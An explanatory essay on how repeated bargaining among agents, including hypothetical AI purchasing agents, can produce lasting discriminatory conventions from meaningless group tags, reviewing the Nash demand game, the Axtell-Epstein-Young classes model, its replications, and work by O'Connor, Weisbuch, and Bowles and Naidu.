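# How populations of AI agents might lock humans or minorities into disadvantaged roles

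## The question and the division game behind it

An agent population is a group of agents that interact repeatedly and adjust their behaviour based on past interactions. The agents may be people, simple computer programs or language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps, usually with a record of past events in its prompt. Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have modelled how such populations come to share rules for dividing things. Some of the rules that emerge give one group less than another only because of a visible label. Companies now let AI agents buy, sell and negotiate, so these agents could develop such rules too, leaving a minority of agents, or the people they deal with, worse off.

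In an invented example, a few hundred companies each run a purchasing agent, and the agents trade software licences and spare computing time with one another thousands of times a month. If a buyer would pay up to $200 and a seller would accept $100, the trade produces a gain of $100, and the price determines how they split it. Every message shows whether the sender is hosted on the Blue or the Orange platform. The two platforms are equally good, all the agents use the same model, and nobody has given them instructions about colour. After some months, Blue agents ask for $70 of every $100 of gain when trading with Orange agents, and Orange agents accept the remaining $30. Agents on the same platform still split the gain evenly.

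The colour here is a tag, a visible mark of group membership that has no bearing on ability or need. Agents can base their behaviour on it. The question is whether a lasting hierarchy like this one can arise among agents that start out alike.

Parts of the case already exist. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that companies can give agents a budget on Amazon's software marketplace and set rules for which purchases still go to a person. Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that he expects agents to make small, high-volume purchases alone, while people stay involved in deals of seven figures or more. Agents are also negotiating supplier contracts, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026).

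*Project Deal* (2026) gives a more detailed record of language-model agents splitting gains. The AI company Anthropic had its Claude models haggle over the belongings of 69 employees, who could not step in once trading began. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, Anthropic gave some employees a weaker model, and those employees got worse prices. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Participants rated the deals equally fair with either model. The price gap came from a real difference in ability, not from a tag. The question is whether a similar gap could open between equally capable agents.

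### The Nash demand game

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) represents such splits with the Nash demand game, a standard model in which two players each demand a share of a resource. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than the whole, and otherwise both get nothing. The game suits any situation where many splits are possible, the parties prefer different ones, and demanding too much ruins the deal. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) lists trade agreements, sharecropping contracts and the sharing of housework as examples.

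Axtell and colleagues let agents demand only 30, 50 or 70 percent. In each cell of the table, the first number goes to the agent and the second to its partner.

| | Partner demands 70 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent demands 70 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **70, 30** |
| Agent demands 50 | 0, 0 | **50, 50** | 50, 30 |
| Agent demands 30 | **30, 70** | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

An agent's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it expects others to do. Demanding 30 always yields 30, because it is compatible with every demand the partner can make. Demanding 50 yields 50 unless the partner demands 70. Demanding 70 yields 70 only if the partner demands 30.

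Suppose an agent judges its next partner by the last ten it met:

- If two of the ten demanded 70 and eight demanded 50, then demanding 30, 50 or 70 is worth 30, 40 or 0 on average, and the best reply is 50.
- If five demanded 70 and five demanded 50, the values are 30, 25 and 0, and the agent does best to settle for 30.
- If four demanded 70 and six demanded 30, the values are 30, 30 and 42, and the best reply is 70.

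The three cells in bold are the game's pure equilibria. In each, both players make one definite demand, and neither could gain by changing only their own. All three use up the whole resource. In the unrestricted game, where players may name any percentage, every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, including 90 and 10. Self-interest therefore does not determine how the players divide the resource.

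The Nash game leaves out haggling but keeps the risk that an agent takes when it asks for more. In Project Deal, the two agents that agreed on $65 for the bicycle had begun at $75 and $55. In the Nash game, those opening positions would have led to no deal.

### One group without tags

Agents that all look alike cannot reliably coordinate on either of the two unequal equilibria. One agent would have to demand 70 and the other 30, but they have no way to tell which of them should demand 70. Demanding 50 is the only rule that every agent can follow with every partner. This rule, called the equity norm, is a convention, which means a pattern of behaviour that each agent does best to follow as long as the others follow it.

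The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose work O'Connor reviews, studied whether a population would reach the equity norm without anyone planning it. He used replicator dynamics, a rule under which strategies become more common when they earn more than average and less common when they earn less. This can represent either biological reproduction or imitation. According to *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split*, populations in such models reach equal division about 62% of the time from randomly chosen starting mixes. They do so more reliably in spatial models, and also when agents tend to meet partners who use the same strategy.

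Populations that miss the equity norm settle into a lasting fractious state, in which they share no norm and agents often demand too much or too little. Some agents demand 70 and others demand 30, and the mix is stable because both kinds earn the same on average. If a fraction *x* of the population demands 30, then demanding 70 earns 70*x* on average and demanding 30 earns 30, so the two are equal when *x* is 3/7. O'Connor describes most agents in this state as making the low demand, which is true of milder splits such as 40 and 60, but with 30 and 70 a slight majority make the high demand. At that mix, about a third of all meetings pair two high demanders, who get nothing, and nearly a fifth pair two low demanders, who leave 40 percent unclaimed. Everyone averages 30, compared with 50 under the equity norm. An agent that tried demanding 50 would average only about 21, so no agent gains by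 compromising alone.

In *The Evolution of Conventions*, the economist H. Peyton Young (1993) modelled agents that choose a best reply to incomplete information about past play but occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes are very rare, one convention typically holds almost all of the time over the very long run. Game theorists call that convention stochastically stable. In the division game it is the equal split, as Axtell and colleagues note, although a population may spend a long time in a fractious state before reaching it.

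In all of these results, each agent pursues only its own payoff, and equal division tends to win because it wastes nothing. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models a population in which some agents also care about fairness. These inequity-averse agents value an outcome at their own share minus a fraction of the gap between the two shares. If that fraction is one quarter, taking 25 while the partner takes 75 is worth only 12.5. Pairs of agents learn by bargaining repeatedly, and their material gains determine which type multiplies. Inequity-averse agents displace selfish ones however small a proportion of the population they start as, though this result depends on how quickly different pairs reach agreement and on which agreement they reach. So a single group tends toward equal division whether or not its agents care about fairness.

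### What a tag changes

If half the agents get a blue tag and half an orange one, each agent can hold two rules, one for its own group and one for the other. O'Connor writes these as a pair, so an agent with the strategy "Medium, Low" demands 50 from its own group and 30 from the other. Within each group, the members may still reach the equity norm or a fractious state. Between the groups, there are three stable outcomes: both demand 50, blues demand 70 and oranges 30, or the reverse.

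O'Connor, in *Dynamics of Inequity*, calls the tag a "symmetry breaker". It shows which of two partners should ask for more, information that the untagged population lacked. Under the rule "blues get more", an orange agent whose blue partner demands 70 gets 30 by demanding 30 and nothing by demanding more. A blue agent whose orange partner demands 30 gets 70 by demanding 70 and less by demanding less, so neither has a reason to deviate. The rule is a discriminatory norm, a convention in which one tagged group demands the larger share and the other accepts the smaller.

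It is also efficient because no deal fails and nothing goes unclaimed, so the two groups together earn as much from dealing with each other as they would under the equity norm. Equal division therefore loses the advantage that made it succeed in a single group. The blues get the whole benefit of the coordination. An orange agent still gets 30 from each blue partner, the same as its average in a fractious state, while a blue agent's average rises from 30 to 70.

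*Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, by Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, gives the general result that social categories create inequitable equilibria that are not possible without them. The literature is less uniform about how often populations reach one. By O'Connor's account, when Axtell and colleagues simulated tagged agents, the groups most often reached equal division with each other, but they also repeatedly reached the two unequal norms. O'Connor still expects unfairness to be the usual outcome in real societies, because real groups differ in size, power and information, and each difference makes an unequal norm more likely. For groups that are alike in every respect, the models support the weaker claim that inequality regularly arises.

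Unlike the division game, some games have no equal settlement. In the hawk-dove game, each player is either aggressive (hawk) or passive (dove), and the only pure equilibria pair one hawk with one dove, with the hawk better off. Two purchasing agents that want the same discounted block of server time are in roughly this position, since one of them has to back off. O'Connor cites models by Hoffmann and by Amadae and Watts in which one tagged group ends up always playing dove. Division of labour has a similar structure, because two partners succeed only if they take on different jobs, and one job may be better. O'Connor's example is a society in which men do paid work and women do housework. Tags solve a coordination problem in these games, because partners can use each other's tags to avoid choosing the same role. But unless the agents find a way to take turns, the same group gets the worse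 role every time.

### Norms, favouritism and learned bias

Orange agents could do worse than Blue agents for reasons other than a discriminatory norm, and the remedies would then be different.

A discriminatory norm depends on matching expectations. Orange agents ask for 30 because they expect Blue agents to demand 70, and Blue agents demand 70 because they expect Orange agents to ask for 30. Given what they expect of Blue agents, Orange agents act in their own interest by asking for 30, even though they get the smaller share.

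In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than others. If Blue agents answer messages from Blue agents first, and Orange agents do the same for Orange, both groups show favouritism, but neither has to rank above the other. O'Connor treats in-group favouritism as a separate factor that tends to disadvantage the smaller group in bargaining.

Bias learned from data is present before an agent makes its first deal. Suppose a language model has learned from human writing to quote higher prices to buyers with certain surnames. An agent built on that model would do the same with its first customer, even though it has no record of past partners.

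Running the same population many times from a fresh start can help tell these causes apart. If the groups are otherwise alike, a norm that arose by chance should favour Blue in some runs and Orange in others, whereas a learned bias should hurt the same group each time. With favouritism, members of both groups would treat their own group better. The causes can also combine, since a slight learned bias might decide which group an otherwise arbitrary convention favours, and the convention could then persist without that bias. Experiments that put group labels on language-model agents are therefore easier to interpret when the labels are invented.

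### How little it takes

According to O'Connor, unequal norms need only three preconditions: agents recognise social categories, condition their behaviour on them, and learn to take actions that benefit themselves. Neither prejudice nor coercion is required. O'Connor grants that models of free bargaining therefore miss much of how real oppression arose, especially colonial rule. These models do show that unequal norms can form without force.

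A purchasing agent meets the first two conditions if its partner's platform appears in its prompt and affects its offers. Whether it meets the third depends on how its owner set it up. An agent can learn which demands are profitable if it keeps a record of which ones succeeded, or if its owner retrains it on its profits. An agent that starts every deal without a record, and whose model never changes, has much less to learn from.

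The list also assumes that agents cannot change their tags. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues point out that earlier models typically assume rigid, easily observed categories. If an Orange agent could move to the Blue platform at no cost, it would get 70 from the Oranges that stayed, and others would follow until no one was left to accept 30.

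## How classes emerge from meaningless tags

A discriminatory norm persists once everyone expects it, but that doesn't explain how it arises in a population that starts without one. Axtell and colleagues built a computer model to test whether chance alone could produce such a norm. Their agents have no group loyalty and cannot see what the population as a whole is doing. Each agent acts on its memory of how past partners behaved.

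### From memory to demand

In every period the model pairs agents at random, with enough pairs that each agent plays once on average. Each agent in a pair demands 30 (Low), 50 (Medium) or 70 (High). Agents keep a separate list for each tag, containing the demands of the last *m* partners who carried it. The list does not show which individual made a demand, so an agent treats one Blue agent's behaviour as evidence about all Blue agents.

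Before its next deal, the agent looks up the list for its partner's tag and assumes that this partner will behave as the earlier ones did. If the shares of High, Medium and Low on the list are *h*, *m′* and *l*, the three possible demands have these expected payoffs:

- Low earns 30.
- Medium earns 50(*m′* + *l*).
- High earns 70*l*.

The agent makes the demand with the highest value and chooses at random between ties. With a small probability ε, it instead picks one of the three demands at random, which represents mistakes, experiments or copying. A random pick matches the best reply a third of the time, so when ε is 0.2 the agent deviates from its best reply in about 13% of decisions.

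Suppose an Orange agent remembers ten Blue partners, of whom five demanded High, three Medium and two Low. Against these partners, demanding Low earns an average of 30, Medium 25 and High 14, so the agent asks for 30. It can do so without believing that most Blue agents are aggressive, because Medium stops being better than Low once four in ten remembered partners have demanded High.

The Blue partner now adds that decision to its memory of Orange demands. Suppose the memory previously held four Lows, four Mediums and two Highs. Medium was worth 40 to the Blue agent and High only 28, so it had been asking for half. Each time an Orange agent demands Low, that Low may replace an old Medium. After one such replacement, High is worth 35. After a second, it is worth 42, more than the 40 from Medium, so the Blue agent switches to High.

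The Blue agent's next Orange partner may have met aggressive Blue agents less often than the first one did. If it remembers four Highs and six Mediums, it expects the same payoff from demanding Low or Medium. With one more High in place of a Medium, the expected payoff from Medium falls to 25, and this agent demands Low too. As Orange agents concede, Blue agents demand High more often, which leads more Orange agents to concede. Under the same rules, slightly different early meetings would have produced the opposite result.

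The early beliefs can be wrong. Axtell and colleagues describe an agent that asks for Low because it happens to have met only agents who demanded High, although most of the population is about to ask for Low as well. But when agents act on a false belief about a group, they change what its members learn, and if enough agents do this, the belief can become true.

*Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2021) illustrates the end of this process with two agents, each of which remembers the other's last four demands. The first remembers one Medium and three Highs, so it demands Low. The second remembers four Lows, so it demands High. That High replaces the Medium in the first agent's memory, and if neither agent ever makes a random demand, neither will change its demand again.

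### Four histories from one rule

Axtell and colleagues then ran the model with 100 agents, 50 with a dark tag and 50 with a light one. Every agent had a memory of 20 and an ε of 0.2. The runs differed only in their random starting state but produced four different social orders.

| Periods | Among dark agents | Among light agents | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Near-equal split | Near-equal split | Near-equal split |
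| 150 | Near-equal split | Fractious | Near-equal split |
| 225 | Equal split | Equal split | Dark demands 70, light 30 |
| 260 | Equal split | Fractious | Dark demands 70, light 30 |

The third history is the pattern from the invented market of Blue and Orange purchasing agents. It took about 11,000 deals, and each agent made a little over a hundred of them with members of the other group. The payoffs of 70 and 30 apply only if everyone follows the norm. If one demand in five is random, some deals fail and the payoffs fall to about 58 and 27 by the same arithmetic, but the dark agents still get more than twice as much.

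Axtell and colleagues found the fourth history the most interesting and called it "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". The light agents give way to dark ones and also fail to settle on a norm among themselves. About half of all meetings are within a group, so in the third history, leaving random demands aside, a dark agent averages roughly 60 per deal and a light agent 40. In the fourth, light agents get 30 or less from one another too, so their average falls to about 30, while dark agents stay at 60. The dark agents gain nothing from this loss. Each light agent is still choosing its best reply, so none can repair the situation alone.

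Dessalles, Galam and Phan (2006) point out in *Emergence in multi-agent systems, part II* that the classes exist only for an outside observer, since all an agent has is a list of demands. They changed the model so that agents form an explicit representation of the dominant class once there is one. Class behaviour could then become stochastically stable, whereas in the original model only the equal split is. This matters for language-model agents because one that keeps notes in plain language could easily write down that Blue partners usually hold out for 70.

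### How often it happens

Four chosen runs show that each outcome is possible, but not how common it is. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, rebuilt the model and tried to reproduce its results. They succeeded for a single untagged group. Their agents reached either the equity norm or a fractious state and, as in the original, took longer to leave the fractious state when they had longer memories.

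In the tagged version, with the original 100 agents and memories of 20 entries, they never saw a division emerge between the groups, and they contacted Axtell to make sure they had the decision rule right. They saw divisions after cutting the population to 20 agents, the memory to five entries and ε to 0.05, but even then any outcome other than the equal split was very unlikely.

Changing how agents decide had a much larger effect. In *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares had already tried a cruder rule, under which an agent treats the most frequent demand on its list as certain. If a list holds four Lows, three Mediums and three Highs, an agent using the original rule expects average payoffs of 30, 35 and 28 from demanding Low, Medium and High, so it asks for half. Under the cruder rule it expects a Low and demands 70. Every kind of division in the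 original paper then appeared easily. Poza and colleagues defend this rule as closer to how people decide, since people do not seem to average over everything they remember. The replication therefore supports the mechanism, but classes rarely emerge under the exact rule that Axtell and colleagues described, at least from the starting points that Poza and colleagues used.

Those starting points may account for the mismatch. Poza and colleagues filled each agent's memory with random demands. An agent that remembers equal numbers of High, Medium and Low demands expects to earn about 23 by asking for High, 33 by asking for Medium and 30 by asking for Low, so it asks for Medium, which is half. A memory of 20 random entries is usually fairly close to that balance, so most agents begin by asking for half, and the group starts close to the equity norm. A memory of five entries is more often lopsided,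 and in a group of ten agents a few lopsided memories make up a large part of what the group believes.

In one of their untagged runs, by contrast, Axtell and colleagues started the agents near the point where all three demands are worth the same. At that point, about 40% of remembered demands are High, 43% Low and only 17% Medium, so chance can affect the outcome much more. They describe the starting conditions of the tagged runs only as random. If those runs also began near that point, the two sets of results need not conflict.

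Poza and colleagues also tested agents that begin with almost no memory and build it up deal by deal, as a newly deployed purchasing agent would, but only in the untagged model. An agent that remembers a single demand answers a High with a Low and a Low with a High, so two of the three possible memories lead it away from the middle demand. These populations first drifted toward a fractious state and took longer to reach the equity norm, but random demands eventually brought them there.

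LaCroix and O'Connor likewise started tagged agents with empty memories, but left out random demands. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of settings, with between 10 and 100 agents in two equal groups. Every trial ended either in equal division between the groups or in one of the two discriminatory norms. When the groups had equal bargaining power, each was equally likely to be disadvantaged. Larger populations tended to reach equal division more often, which fits with Poza and colleagues having struggled to produce classes among 100 agents.

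### Learning by imitation

Most of the models in O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) instead use the replicator dynamics, with agents copying their more successful peers. Watkins and Smead (2020), in a review of the book, give the version O'Connor used:

new share of a strategy = old share × (its expected payoff ÷ the average payoff)

Agents bargain with members of both groups but imitate only their own. In a lecture, O'Connor illustrates one step of this process with a resource worth 10. Suppose 20% of possible partners demand 4, half demand 5 and 30% demand 6. Demanding 4 then earns 4 on average, demanding 5 earns 3.5, and demanding 6 earns 1.2. If the learning agents have the same mix of strategies, their average payoff is 2.91. In the next round, the share demanding 4 rises from 20% to about 27% and the share demanding 5 from 50% to 60%, while the share demanding 6 falls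 from 30% to 12%.

Each group adapts to the other's current mix of demands. If 80% of Orange agents happened to demand 4 from Blue agents, with the rest evenly divided between 5 and 6, a Blue agent would earn an average of 4.8 by demanding 6 and 4.5 by demanding 5. Demanding 6 would spread among the Blues, which would give the Oranges even more reason to stay at 4. This can happen without any agent remembering its past partners.

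O'Connor wrote in 2022 that this basic model reaches unfair outcomes with high probability under many reasonable conditions. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) reports how often different outcomes occur in a richer game, in which two partners first divide the work and then divide the reward. Each partner chooses to shirk, work or toil, and the project fails if they do too little in total. If it succeeds, each demands 4, 5 or 6 of the 10 units it produces. An outcome counts as inequitable when rewards do not match contributions, so a group that does more work and gets a larger reward is treated equitably.

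They started two identical groups from 100 million random mixes of strategies and let strategies spread by imitation. In a second version, agents could adjust their demand to how hard their partner had worked. As a check, they put this second version into a model like that of Axtell and colleagues, with ten agents that remember past partners. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each arrangement between the groups.

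| Arrangement between the groups | Imitation, fixed demands | Imitation, demands depend on partner's work | Memory, demands depend on partner's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal work, equal pay | 20.0 | 31.4 | 34.4 |
| One group works more and earns more | 11.4 | 3.0 | 17.1 |
| Equal work, unequal pay | 16.6 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| One group works more for equal pay | 33.4 | 46.2 | 22.0 |
| One group works more and earns less | 18.6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |

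With fixed demands, more than two-thirds of runs ended in an inequitable arrangement. When agents could respond to each other's effort, this fell to 56%, and in another 9% of runs one group contained both harder and lazier workers, whose partners rewarded them accordingly. In the memory-based check, a little under half of runs ended inequitably. When Cochran and O'Connor varied the project's value and the size of the possible demands in the fixed-demand version, equitable arrangements never exceeded 44% of runs.

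These percentages do not apply directly to the simple division game. Splitting the work as well as the reward creates more ways to be unequal, and only one of the nine stable arrangements between the groups has equal work and equal reward. If all nine were equally likely, that one would occur in 11% of runs, less than the 20% observed. Comparing the results with the same game without tags is a better way to measure the tags' effect. In a single undivided population, everyone ended up with equal work and equal reward in 60% of runs, three times as often as with two tagged groups.

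The starting mixes matter here too. Drawing the proportions at random produces many populations in which one whole group begins with a strong leaning toward high or low demands. Filling each agent's memory with random entries rarely does, because the agents' differences average out across the group. Cochran and O'Connor say there is nothing special about their choice of starting mixes and that another might be justified. In their memory-based model, too, equal work and equal pay became more common as the population grew. Identical groups can become unequal in all these models, but how often this happens depends heavily on how balanced the groups' first expectations are, how many agents there are and how they turn experience into a demand. Classes are more likely to form in a small pool of agents with short records than in a large market of agents with long records and no initial leanings,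 which would probably reach equal division.

### What the models can explain

The model of Axtell and colleagues shows that lasting discrimination can arise without prejudice or any difference in ability or power. Anyone explaining a particular inequality still has to check for these causes, because they may have produced it.

Watkins and Smead use a distinction from O'Connor's book to assess how much such arguments establish. A how-possibly explanation gives one way something could have come about. A how-plausibly explanation also needs conditions that are likely to have held in the real world, and a how-minimally explanation identifies the fewest conditions that would produce the result. They accept that O'Connor's models offer how-possibly explanations but doubt some of the stronger claims.

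One of their doubts is about O'Connor's argument that gender exists because it helps people divide labour. Most of the models begin with two groups that everyone can already tell apart, so they don't explain why a population would use that distinction and not another. Watkins and Smead built a model in which people could coordinate by two genders or by three equally common eye colours. In 1,000 simulations, 61.1% of populations came to use eye colour and 38.9% gender. Three colours work better because two random people differ in eye colour two-thirds of the time but in gender only half the time. When Watkins and Smead added height, which differs between any two people, the share of populations using gender fell to 29.6%. They conclude that populations settle on a two-way division when it is more noticeable at the outset or arrives first, not because it coordinates people better.

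Purchasing agents would face a similar choice among visible marks, such as the hosting platform, the model version or the age of an account. The bargaining models describe what happens after agents start basing their behavior on one of these marks, but do not predict which one it will be.

The other main doubt is about history. Watkins and Smead argue that power and precedent more plausibly explain most real inequality. They are criticizing O'Connor's account of why minorities lose out, which depends on unequal group sizes, and they cite apartheid, under which a powerful minority oppressed the majority. Their point about power also applies to models with equal groups, since real groups have seldom met on equal terms. Their point about precedent is less of an objection, because precedent is what carries a norm forward in these models. A population whose first generation learned to give way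 under threat could keep doing so for the reasons that Axtell and colleagues describe. But the symmetric model leaves out where the first expectations came from.

This account also cannot explain why the same group loses in many separate societies. Cochran and O'Connor note that, across cultures, women tend to do more of the total work of supporting a household. Some further cause must make such a consistent outcome more likely, even if a convention then keeps it in place.

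O'Connor's later statements are cautious on this point. According to the 2022 paper, the models do not exactly match the philosopher Charles Mills's account of a "racial contract", because Mills describes an agreement among white people that excludes everyone else, with no bargain between the races. When the science magazine Nautilus asked whether the models play out in the real world, O'Connor answered "maybe", adding that they at least show how easily inequity can emerge between social groups.

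There is some direct evidence that people can do what the simulated agents do. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) randomly gave half their participants a red label and half a blue one and had them play the hawk-dove game. A convention that favoured one colour developed, although the colours meant nothing. This is good evidence that people will use an arbitrary label to decide who backs down, but weaker evidence about dividing money, where an equal split is always available. According to O'Connor, people in bargaining experiments almost always find that split. They already have a norm of fairness, which the agents in these models would have to learn.

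## Why unequal conventions last once they form

Once Blue agents expect to get 70 from Orange agents, an Orange agent that asks for half usually gets nothing instead of 30. Blue agents sometimes make random demands, but these help the Orange agent only slightly. In the tagged runs that Axtell and colleagues reported, about 13% of Blue demands would have been Medium or Low by accident, so an Orange agent that always asked for half would have averaged just under 7 per deal.

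A lone Orange agent that holds out for half also does little to change what Blue agents expect. Each Blue agent judges Orange agents by the last 20 it met, and keeps demanding High until at least six of those 20 have asked for half. If one of 50 Orange agents always asks for half, it accounts for an average of only 0.4 of those 20 encounters. About 15 of the 50 would have to hold out together before a typical Blue agent had met six, and each would lose 30 per deal in the meantime. Blue agents gain from the norm, so they have no reason to abandon it first.

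### Which norm is easier to upset

So only a run of demands that are not best replies can end the norm, and Young developed a way to compare conventions by how long a run is needed to end each one. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still spends a lasting fraction of its time near it as the probability of deviation, ε, approaches zero. Using Young's method, Axtell and colleagues found that the tagged model has only one such state, equal division both between and within the groups, if memories are long and the population is large relative to memory length.

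Counting the mistakes needed to change one agent's demand shows why equality has the advantage. Under equal division, all 20 entries in the agent's memory are Medium. If partners then demand High by mistake until Highs fill a share *h* of the memory, the agent can expect 50(1 − *h*) from demanding Medium and 30 from demanding Low. These are equal when *h* is 2/5, so the agent is indifferent with eight Highs in memory and demands Low with nine.

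Under the discriminatory norm, a Blue agent's list for Orange partners holds 20 Lows. If Mediums replace a share *q* of them, High earns 70(1 − *q*) and Medium earns 50. Medium becomes the better demand once *q* exceeds 2/7, which takes six Mediums. Every other kind of mistake must happen more times to change an agent's demand. It would take 15 mistaken Lows to move an agent away from equal division, and at least nine mistaken demands from Blue agents to make an Orange agent stop demanding Low.

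Eight mistakes are much less likely than six because the probabilities multiply. If ε is 0.1, any particular wrong demand comes up one time in 30. A list of 20 then contains six or more mistaken Mediums in about one in 28,000 cases, and eight or more mistaken Highs in about one in 7.5 million. The six Mediums are therefore about 265 times as common as the eight Highs. If ε is 0.01, they are more than 27,000 times as common. This ratio keeps growing as ε approaches zero, which is why the population then spends almost all its time at equal division.

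How much more stable equal division is than an unequal norm depends on how unequal the norm is. With demands of 40, 50 and 60, the thresholds are 1/5 for leaving equal division and 1/6 for leaving the unequal norm, so four entries out of 20 are enough to unsettle either one. By this measure, a mildly discriminatory norm is almost as stable as equal division.

One agent's change of mind does not overturn a norm, and the full proof compares paths away from the norm across the whole population. The path that needs the fewest mistakes might begin with a Blue agent whose six latest entries are Mediums. It now asks for half, and it keeps doing so for 15 deals even if every partner demands Low, because the new Lows first push older Lows off its list. If chance pairs it with the same Orange agent in all of these deals, that agent's list fills with Mediums, and after 13 of them asking for half becomes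 its best reply too. The pair then needs no more mistakes, and it can convert others in the same way.

The proof counts only the mistakes along this path, because the probability of the pairings it requires does not depend on ε and so drops out of the comparison as ε goes to zero. But among 100 agents, the same two will practically never meet 13 times in a row. Stochastic stability identifies which convention eventually prevails, but not how long that takes.

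### How long the long run is

Axtell and colleagues simulated ten untagged agents starting in the fractious state, with ε at 0.1, and counted the periods until the equity norm took hold. This took more than 100,000 periods on average with memories of 13 entries, and about a million with 18. The wait grew exponentially with memory length and with the number of agents. In one of their simulations, the fractious state lasted more than a billion periods.

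According to Poza and colleagues, the delay occurs because agents in the fractious state remember almost nothing but High and Low demands, and Medium is never the best reply to those memories. Medium demands therefore appear only at random, with probability ε/3, and the fractious state lasts until enough of them occur close together. In the researchers' simulations, the delay was also longer when the High and Low demands were further apart.

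Class regimes lasted even longer, so long that Axtell and colleagues did not measure their duration. Even with settings that should have made escape easy (ten agents in each group, memories of ten entries and ε at 0.1), exits were too rare to study, whereas comparable fractious states gave way after about a thousand periods. They also could not calculate exactly how long the regimes would last, because even ten untagged agents with ten entries each have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations of memories.

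The convention lasts even though three mistaken Mediums among its ten entries are enough to make a Blue agent ask for half. By chance alone, about one Blue list in 270 should contain that many at any given time. But when one Blue agent switches, its Orange partners keep meeting the other nine Blue agents, who still demand High. An Orange agent needs more than six Mediums among its last ten entries before it does better by asking for half. Usually the mistaken entries will drop off the Blue agent's list long before that, and it will go back to demanding High.

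Axtell and colleagues say such populations have "broken ergodicity", a term from physics. A system is ergodic if its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started. Their model is ergodic when agents make random mistakes, because it can then move from any state to any other. Its ergodicity is broken for practical purposes if it is very unlikely to leave some region within the time that matters. The chance of leaving is roughly the population's lifetime multiplied by the rate of transitions. If a transition takes a million periods on average and the population lasts a thousand, the chance is about one in a thousand, which is the cutoff that Axtell and colleagues suggest. The starting point then decides the outcome, whichever state stochastic stability favours in the long run. This is lock-in, where a state lasts longer than the population's relevant lifetime, even if it would eventually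 end.

An agent plays about once per period, so a million periods means a million interactions per agent, which Axtell and colleagues consider impossible in human societies. A person who bargained once a day would need more than 2,700 years. A software agent that made a deal every minute would need less than two. It is tempting to conclude that fast agents would escape bad norms that trap people, but that is an inference from the model, and there are several reasons to doubt it:

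- The million-period figure is for ten agents leaving a fractious state. Class regimes last longer, and larger populations take exponentially longer.
- Software agents can keep long records. The wait rose about tenfold between 13 and 18 entries. If it kept rising at that rate, 50 entries would mean more than a trillion periods, or tens of thousands of years at one deal per second.
- Fast agents do not necessarily make many deals. If 300 purchasing agents made 3,000 deals a month between them, each would take part in 20, and a million would take over 4,000 years.
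- Speed also helps the norm to form. One of the class systems described earlier appeared after 225 periods, which is under four hours at a deal a minute.

Speed would help most in a small pool of agents with short records, which is also where classes form most easily.

The wait also depends on how agents make mistakes. With a fixed error rate, an agent experiments just as often after a thousand successes as after a thousand failures. *Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2017) removes this assumption from the model. Each agent keeps a score for each of the three demands. After every deal, all its scores fall by 5%, and it adds its profit to the score of the demand it made. The agent chooses demands with higher scores more often, so it experiments less as the gap between its scores grows.

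Under the discriminatory norm, a Blue agent's score for High settles at 14 and an Orange agent's score for Low settles at 6. At the settings Weisbuch used for tagged populations, the choice formula implies that an Orange agent deviates about once in 80,000 deals and a Blue agent about once in 700 billion. Weisbuch concludes that the discriminatory state is a true attractor, a state that the population settles into, rather than a long transient. This is a stronger case for persistence than the original model provided. In these simulations, though, populations reached the discriminatory state only if the groups' initial scores already leaned that way. Weisbuch therefore disputes that classes emerge from unbiased beginnings and suggests that wars and invasions often supplied the initial bias.

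### When deviation is deliberate

People who defy an unequal norm, for example by striking or refusing to give up a seat on a bus, usually know which way they want it to change, so random mistakes are a poor way to represent their actions. In *Persistent Institutions*, Bowles and Naidu (2008) therefore let agents deviate only toward terms that would be better for their own group if everyone adopted them, which means that an agent that already has its preferred terms never deviates.

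They apply this to a contract game, in which both sides propose terms and get nothing unless the proposals match. The only difference from the division game is that compatible demands can fail. For example, if a Blue agent offers an equal split and an Orange agent asks for only 30, neither gets anything. The game suits arrangements that both sides have to recognise before they can work together, such as a form of land tenure.

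Suppose the only possible terms are an equal split and a 70/30 split in favour of Blue. The table shows what share of one group would have to deviate at the same time to make the other group switch.

| Change of terms | Orange agents deviating | Blue agents deviating |
|---|---|---|
| From 70/30 to equal | 58% | 38% |
| From equal to 70/30 | 42% | 63% |

When agents deviate at random, the unequal contract ends most easily if 38% of Blue agents offer equal terms by mistake, because Orange agents accept the better deal. The equal contract ends most easily if 42% of Orange agents propose worse terms for themselves. In both cases the group that starts the change loses by it, which Bowles and Naidu find historically implausible. When agents deviate deliberately, they only attempt changes that would benefit their own group, so it takes 58% of Orange agents to end the unequal contract and 63% of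 Blue agents to end the equal one. Equality still has a slight advantage if the groups are the same size.

It loses that advantage if the Orange group is more than about 7% larger. Changing the terms requires a certain share of the group to deviate at once, which is less likely in a large group. If each Orange agent defies the norm 20% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least seven in 12 do so together is about 1 in 256. For 14 in 24, the same proportion, it is about 1 in 24,000. Bowles and Naidu attribute the advantage of small groups simply to chance, because the share of members who deviate varies more in a small group. The effect does not depend on free-riding. If deviation were random, a larger Orange group would instead protect equality, since more Orange agents would have to make the same mistake.

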